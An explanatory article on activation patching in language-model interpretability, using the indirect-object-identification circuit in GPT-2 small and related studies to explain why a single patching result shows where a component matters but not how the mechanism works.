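# Why a single activation patching result does not establish a mechanism in a language model

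## What an activation patching experiment measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model matter for a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies an activation (numbers that part of the model computes while producing its answer) from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard tool for localisation, which means identifying the components responsible for a function. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

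An activation patching experiment measures how much a model's output changes when a component's activation is replaced with one from another run. Most people who run these experiments want to know how the model gets its answer. A large change suggests that the component is an important part of that process, but the measurement alone doesn't establish this.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the residual stream and adds its output to it.

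Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives that position and every earlier one an attention weight, with the weights summing to one. It then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

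GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers label each head by its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

### Three runs and a fraction

An activation patching experiment starts with two prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. A common test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. A model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt with the same length, names and grammar, but the correct answer is now "John". The experiment then runs the model three times.

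1. In the clean run, the model reads the clean prompt and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the corrupted prompt and the experimenter records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but at one component the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. Everything later in the network recomputes from the altered value.

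To score the result, one needs a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The usual choice for IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda, following earlier work, put the patched run on a scale between the other two:

restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that patching a single head raises the corrupted run to +0.6. The patch has then restored (0.6 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 60% of the effect. It changes the output from "John" being about twenty times as probable as "Mary" to "Mary" being a little under twice as probable as "John".

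With a symmetrical pair like this one, the halfway point on the scale is a logit difference of zero, where the model has no preference between the names. A patch that removed the preference for "John" and added no information about "Mary" would therefore score 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about a version of this problem. The corrupted run assigns high probability to the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that probability and raise the logit difference. They advise also looking at the two answers' scores separately. The fraction can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, because some components push against the right answer and some patches overshoot.

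Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, while noising inserts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run, while noising tests whether the model needs that activation to maintain the behaviour. If components simply added their effects, noising the head in the example would lower the clean run by the same 3.6, from +3 to −0.6. Effects in real models need not add this way. Noising the same head might lower the clean run only to +1.8 (again an invented figure), leaving 80% of the effect even though denoising had restored 60%. Both measurements would be correct. Some recent work routinely measures both directions. For example, the method in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026)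 scores each set of heads on removal and recovery together.

Researchers learn little from one patch on one prompt pair, so in practice they sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains in adapting these tools for non-experts. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output in turn, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. But every patch in a sweep still compares two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and the same sentence about Joe Biden with "America". Patching between the two will find components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It will miss whatever part of the model determines that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing on both prompts. Its patching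 effect would be close to zero even though the model could not answer without it.

### Other ways to score the output

Besides the logit difference, two metrics are common. The first is the probability of the right answer, and the patching effect is then that probability in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

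KL(clean, other) = sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) × log( P_clean(t) / P_other(t) )

The divergence between two runs' output distributions is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The patching effect is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run.

Each metric responds to different changes in the output. A component that raises the logits of all names equally raises the probability of "Mary" but doesn't change the logit difference. IOI researchers usually want a metric that ignores such a component. KL divergence responds to any change in the output, relevant or not. Probability also responds unevenly to changes in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of metric, like the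 choice of corrupted prompt, can change which components appear important.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a clean one. The experimenter can set the activation to zero (zero ablation), to its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or to its value on some other prompt (resample ablation, another name for noising). Many researchers prefer the last two because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output.

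Ablation makes it possible to test a whole set of components at once. A circuit is a set of components and connections that, someone claims, carries out a behaviour. To test the claim, one ablates everything outside the circuit and looks at how much of the behaviour survives. The surviving share is the circuit's faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a current form of the definition, with averages over a dataset:

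faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

This definition of faithfulness has the same form as the patching fraction, with the fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run. Other papers define faithfulness differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A value above 100% means the circuit's logit difference favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, and a negative value means it favors the wrong one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the KL divergence between model and circuit, where zero is a perfect score. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the metric and the kind of ablation used.

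### The published circuit for IOI

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model, for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The circuit remains a reference case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task because there is an established account to compare against.

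Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, inserting random first names, places and objects into fixed sentence frames. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. However, it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The circuit describes how the model chooses between the names, given that it will produce one.

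"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that the model identifies the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It attributes this algorithm to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
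| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token just after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final position and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
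| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as name movers do, but push their logits down |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when ablation removes the name movers |

Patching heads one at a time could have revealed very little of this. When Zhang and Nanda later tried it, swapping the second name and scoring by logit difference, every head they detected was in the published circuit, but they found only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both manual inspection and more precise patching.

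Path patching is a more targeted kind of activation patching. Ordinary patching lets a change in one head spread through everything downstream, so its result doesn't show whether the head writes to the output directly or works through other heads. In path patching, Wang and colleagues changed one head's activation, froze all the other heads at their original values, and let the change reach only a chosen receiver, which could be the logits or one particular input of a later head. They took the replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They started at the logits and worked backwards.

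Only a few late heads affected the logits directly. Replacing the activations of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 along the direct path to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. The team needed other kinds of evidence to learn what these heads do. The heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.59, and the more attention a head gave to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads copy names in general, the team computed what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This last test measures what the head's weights do to its input and uses no corrupted prompt.

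Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths from all four to the name movers moved attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". So these heads carry some signal meaning "not John", which could be either the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. An ordinary IOI sentence does not separate the two, so they constructed six datasets, pairing each of three states of the name signal (intact, scrambled or inverted) with each of two states of the position signal (intact or inverted), and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each. Scrambling the name while keeping the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position while keeping the name lowered it to −0.99, and inverting both lowered it to −3.16. To within about 7% of the baseline,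 the logit difference equals 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where a signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when inverted. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than the name does, which would be hard to infer from the size of any single head's effect.

The position signal seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the names but keeping the positions caused a drop less than 8% as large. The team also tested several of these early heads outside the task by running the model on strings of random tokens, each string repeated once. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were still among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the same token, and 2.2 and 4.11 were the two that attended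 most to the preceding token. This is some evidence that the labels describe how the heads behave beyond the task's templates.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole by replacing everything outside it with an average over the three-name prompts. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is good but not decisive, since a smaller circuit with half as many heads did about as well. They therefore added two more criteria. Minimality requires each head to make a difference in at least some setting, and every head did, though sometimes by little more than 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or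 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the earlier 87% is a coincidence), so the circuit leaves out something in the model that contributes to the IOI task.

Wang and colleagues also used the account to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place had no such effect (0.4%), so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

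The researchers acknowledge other gaps in their account. They did not have time for some of the checks they wanted to run on the duplicate token and induction heads. They also left out the MLP blocks. Knocking out any one of the MLP blocks after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together reversed the model's preference, to a logit difference of −1.1. Their account therefore covers only the attention heads, with the MLP blocks running normally.

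### Localisation and mechanism

A localisation finding identifies where in the model an intervention has an effect. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as useful for identifying where signals relevant to a behaviour become causally effective. A mechanism is an account of what information the parts carry, what they do with it, and for which inputs this holds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and point out that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of that role.

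For the IOI pair, the arithmetic above is enough to establish that a head restores 60% of the effect, which is a claim about location. The result is also consistent with a claim about mechanism, that the head copies the name that is not repeated, but it fits other mechanisms equally well. The head might instead pass on that "John" is the repeated name, for a later head to act on, or pass on only that the repeated name came second. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer, the identity of the repeated name and its position all at once, so a head that carries any one of the three can restore the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small has name mover heads, which carry the answer, and S-inhibition heads, which carry a mixture of the repeated name's identity and position.

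Even if further tests showed that the head is a name mover, the claim about mechanism would still be slightly wrong, and no amount of patching on this pair could reveal the error. A name mover cannot detect on its own which name occurs twice. It copies the name it attends to, and on ordinary IOI prompts the S-inhibition heads direct its attention to the unrepeated name. When Wang and colleagues inverted both signals from those heads, the name movers attended to the repeated name and copied it.

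## What one causal effect does and does not imply

A clean patching result proves that the patched activation has a causal influence on the output. The experimenter changes only that activation and lets everything after it recompute. Because the network is deterministic, any change in the output must come from the patch. Causal influence is much harder to establish in most other sciences. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know a neural network's causal model in advance, down to every parameter, and can run long chains of interventions quickly.

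A single activation patching result shows only that the difference between a component's activations on two particular prompts is enough to shift the output in one of the two runs. Claims about mechanisms go further, and several of the obstacles to establishing them would remain even with perfect measurements and large samples.

### What both prompts share

As the Merkel and Biden example showed, a patch can only have an effect where the two runs differ, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark. Patching between "in the city of"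 and "in the country of" shows which parts determine the fact about the Colosseum that the model recalls.

The same choice arises in indirect object identification. Here are three ways to corrupt "Mary and John … John gave", adapted from a longer list by Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary gave" | The right answer and where it first appears | The first two names and their order |
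| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | The right answer | The answer is still the first name |
| "Mary and John … Anna gave" | Whether any name occurs twice | The first two names and their order |

A head that carries only the position of the repeated name will show an effect with the first corruption and none with the second. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small come fairly close to this. By the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, inverting only the name signal, as the second corruption does, should lower the logit difference by about 2.0. Inverting the position signal as well, as the first does, should lower it by about 6.6. The same four heads would then appear more than three times as important in one experiment as in the other. (Measured effects can also differ between templates when the contrast stays the same.)

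### Two algorithms with the same effect

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model outputs the name that is not repeated or just outputs the first name. The two algorithms give these answers:

| Prompt | Name that is not repeated | First name |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John gave" | Mary | Mary |
| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | John | John |
| "John and Mary … John gave" | Mary | John |

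If the first two prompts serve as the clean and corrupted prompts, patching can't distinguish between the algorithms. If one head selects a name and a later head copies it to the output, patching the first head from the clean run makes the corrupted run answer "Mary". This restores 100% of the effect whichever algorithm the head used to select the name. Testing a thousand such pairs with other names would give the same 100% and still not show which algorithm the head uses. Only a prompt like the third, where the repeated name comes first, distinguishes the algorithms.

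Changing only the second "John" to "Mary", as in the usual IOI pair, produces a prompt of this kind. A model that answers "John" to "Mary and John … Mary gave" is not simply outputting the first name. But other explanations remain possible. The rule "output whichever name was not mentioned last" gives the same answers as "output the name that is not repeated" on all three prompts in the table and on every ordinary IOI sentence. Distinguishing the two rules takes something like the extra sentence that Wang and colleagues inserted, "Mary had a good day", which makes both names occur twice while "John" is still the last one mentioned. The model made far more errors with this sentence added, which the last-mention rule doesn't predict. But it still ranked "Mary" above "John" more than three quarters of the time, so detecting repetition can't be all it does either.

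Published accounts can conflict in a similar way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each was partly right, and that the two were hard to compare because their methods differed.

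### AND and OR arrangements

Problems can come from how components combine as well as from the prompts. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third that determines the output. Let 1 stand for the clean value of a component or the output, and 0 for its corrupted value.

| A | B | How the experimenter gets there | Output if A AND B | Output if A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | 1 | 1 |
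| 0 | 1 | Noising A, or denoising B | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Noising B, or denoising A | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |

Noising A and denoising B lead to the same state, but the experimenter compares it with a different baseline each time. In the AND arrangement, noising A takes the output from 1 to 0, while denoising A leaves it at 0. In the OR arrangement, noising A leaves the output at 1, while denoising A takes it from 0 to 1. An experimenter who only denoises will conclude that neither part of an AND matters, and one who only noises will conclude the same about an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering this when choosing whether to noise or denoise. They expect AND arrangements where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR arrangements where heads perform the same function.

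Real components rarely behave this simply. Denoising the hypothetical head from earlier restored 60% of the effect, but noising it removed only 20%, so it behaves partly like one input to an OR.

Denoising one component can fully restore a model's answer even when the answer also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything the head did in the clean run. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

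### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In a plain OR, both components are always active. Some language models have a more awkward kind of redundancy, in which a later component changes its behaviour when an earlier one is removed. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small do this.

McGrath and colleagues measured how large this compensation can be in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts and all later layers recompute their outputs.

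For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also disrupt layers that depend on it. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would reduce the logit by only 0.6. The compensation was also quite systematic at some depths. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

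The two responses have different implications for what the ablated layer was doing, as a toy model in the same paper shows. Let a component's output x normally equal some input u, and let

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is the response of later components. In the erasure case, f = −x, so later components cancel whatever x contributes and y is always 0. In the self-repair case, f is 0 as long as x = u and becomes u otherwise, so y equals u both in normal operation and when an ablation sets x to 0. Setting x to 0 therefore has no effect on y in either case. Yet in the first case x never had any net influence on the output, while in the second it normally supplies all of it.

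Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Later work makes the 70% figure look less general. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several models on text from their general training data, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original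 contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda explicitly reject correcting for self-repair by assuming a fixed 70%.

Some of the compensation comes from the model's final normalization rather than from a backup mechanism. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they caution about the figure's precision. It happens even with heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later attention head or MLP block could respond. This part of self-repair looks more like a side effect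 of the intervention than something the model uses when it runs normally.

The label "backup" is also questionable. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names even when nothing was ablated. They suggest that both groups of heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads usually handle it first on IOI prompts. If so, these heads have a broader ordinary function than the label suggests, since it describes only what ablation revealed on one task.

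Patching can still reveal important components despite self-repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and tend to stand out even after losing 70% of their apparent effect. Self-repair is more likely to mislead when a component's effect is borderline, or when researchers compare components that the model repairs to different degrees.

Later layers may also counteract earlier ones when nobody has intervened. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the team changed the strength of a layer's contribution,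 the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In such models, a patching effect probably combines the patched layer's effect with the next layer's reaction to it. GPT-2, the subject of much early circuit work, did not show the pattern, so experience with it may be a poor guide to models that do.

### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether running enough interventions would rule out all but one explanation, using networks small enough to search very thoroughly. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

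The team trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They enumerated every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that predicted the network's output correctly under every interchange of activations, including some for each algorithm.

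The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so the data can rule out very little. Consistent with this, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

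None of these networks is a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but they reply that someone would need to show why. Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one in their experiments, because no single explanation was simplest. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control behaviour may be good enough for practical purposes. This seems right as long as the rival explanations agree on the inputs one cares about. If they imply different behaviour on new prompts, anyone who wants to predict what the model will do has to choose between them.

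### What a claim about an algorithm must satisfy

Causal abstraction is a framework for stating exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. One writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, then specifies which part of the network's activations represents each variable. To test the match, one runs the network on a base prompt, but replaces the part that represents a variable with its value from a run on a source prompt. One also runs the algorithm on the base prompt, with that variable set to the value it has on the source prompt. If the network implements the algorithm, the two outputs are the same for any base prompt and any source prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs are the same.

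For example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm for IOI with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name in the sentence. The algorithm outputs the other name. Suppose the base prompt is "Mary and John … John gave", with the answer "Mary", and the source prompt is "Anna and Tom … Anna gave", with the answer "Tom". Replacing the variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run changes it from "second" to "first", so the algorithm should now output "John", which is the right answer to neither prompt. If the activation carried the answer itself, the patched run would produce "Tom".

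This test is much more demanding than checking whether a patch has a large effect, and a single patch provides only one case. The result has to hold across many prompts, including source prompts that leave the variable unchanged, where patching should therefore leave the output unchanged.

The framework is weak, however, at the step where researchers specify which part of the activations represents a variable. Information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a map from the activations to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and map back. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are countable, that no layer gives two inputs the same hidden state, and that every layer has some hidden state leading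 to each possible output. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason is roughly that each hidden state then corresponds to only one input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover that input, compute the algorithm's answer, and return a hidden state that makes the network give the same answer. The map itself then implements the algorithm, so the alignment gives no information about how the network works.

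The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps that reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI even when the models were randomly initialised. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, roughly following its own performance on the task. That is a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally, and a linear map can also pick out a misleading direction. Testing on new cases also helps, since the non-linear maps failed when the names in the test prompts did not appear in training.

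Ordinary activation patching avoids this problem because it replaces a head's whole output and trains no map. But its results can still fit more than one explanation. Without training a map, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect assignments in one tiny network.

### What one result can refute

A single result is much stronger evidence against a hypothesis than for one. One clear effect from a head outside a proposed circuit disproves the claim that no outside head affects the answer. A claim about what usually happens is harder to disprove, because one prompt pair might be an exception.

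Finding no effect refutes much less than finding one. A component with no measured effect may do the same thing on both prompts. It may be one of two components that are both needed (an AND), so that restoring it alone (denoising) changes nothing, or one of two that are each sufficient (an OR), so that corrupting it alone (noising) changes nothing. Later layers may also have made up for its loss. Showing that a component does not matter requires ruling out these possibilities, for example by patching in both directions and patching suspected partners together.

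A single experiment is most useful when rival hypotheses predict different answers. In the example with four names, one hypothesis might be that a head carries only whether the giver is the first or second name. If patching that head from the "Anna and Tom" prompt makes the model answer "Tom", that hypothesis is wrong, because "Tom" appears nowhere in the base prompt and must have come from the patched activation.

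## The same prompts with a different corruption or metric

Two researchers can patch the same model on the same clean prompts and identify different components as important. Each has to choose how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the output and how many layers to patch at once, and in 2023 there was little agreement on any of these choices. Zhang and Nanda repeated several published experiments with different choices.

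### Random noise or another word

Researchers commonly made the corrupted run in two ways. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, as when "Mary" replaces the second "John". Gaussian noise keeps the words but adds random numbers to their embeddings, the vectors that represent the words as they enter the model. Despite the name, this is unrelated to noising. The random numbers have a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, enough to destroy much of the information about the words. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to trace how models recall facts.

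Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and the same sentence about Don Shula. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject's name. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with token replacement. Across several window sizes, the noise peaks were two to five times as high. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a narrow band of layers does much of the recall if the corruption is noise, but very little if it is token replacement.

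Noise does not always give the higher peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the effects were up to four times more concentrated with token replacement than with noise, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. So no fixed factor can convert a result from one method to the other.

The choice also affects which attention heads researchers find. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in both ways and scored the output with three metrics. They again counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

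| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
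| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Nine heads appear in the table, but only four (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row. All nine belong to the published circuit, so none of the six combinations picked out an irrelevant head. The combinations differ in which heads they leave out and, for one head, in the direction of the effect. Head 0.10 signals that a name has occurred before, which should help with the task, yet it appears as harmful in two of the noise experiments.

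Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more to disrupt the model than remove information. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement keeps this pattern with the names switched, because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence. With noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers, recovered only 49% of the logit difference under noise, compared with 104% under token replacement.

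This is reasonable evidence that the network behaves abnormally under noise, though Zhang and Nanda call it tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Part of the gap on factual prompts may also arise because the two corruptions remove different information. Replacing Honus Wagner with Don Shula still gives the model a sportsman, so patching measures only what determines the choice between baseball and football. Noise can also hide that the subject is a sportsman, which gives a patch more to restore.

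On other tasks the disagreement was sometimes worse. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 45. Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared under all six combinations. With noise, head 6.1 was harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability. In a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, however, heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared under every combination, usually with the largest effects. Earlier work had identified these as the heads that move the answer into place. A head that appears under every combination is a much safer finding than one that appears in a single row.

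### Which word to corrupt

Even with token replacement, the heads detected can depend on which token is replaced. Zhang and Nanda also replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second "John" unchanged, so that "Mary and John … John gave" might become "Anna and Tom … John gave". Measured by logit difference, this detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads. Replacing the second "John" had detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and only one name mover.

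The published circuit can explain why. Restoring the S-inhibition heads might direct the name movers to the first name in the corrupted prompt, but that name is now "Anna", so copying it does not help the model predict "Mary". Restoring a name mover's output supplies "Mary" directly. Each corruption therefore reveals a different stage of the same process, and a researcher who used only one could easily mistake that stage for the whole process.

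### Why probability can hide a harmful head

Head 11.10 is missing from the second row of the table because a probability cannot fall below zero. After token replacement, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The heads' effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so a head counted as harmful only if it lowered the probability by more than 0.027, almost to zero. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022.

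An invented example shows how lopsided the metric is. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, and patching each of four heads changes only the logit of "Mary". Adding c to a logit multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^c. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, a head is detected if its effect is above +0.033 or below −0.027.

| Change in the logit of "Mary" | New probability | Effect on probability | Detected? |
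|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.186 | +0.156 | Yes |
| +1 | 0.078 | +0.048 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.011 | −0.019 | No |
| −2 | 0.004 | −0.026 | No |

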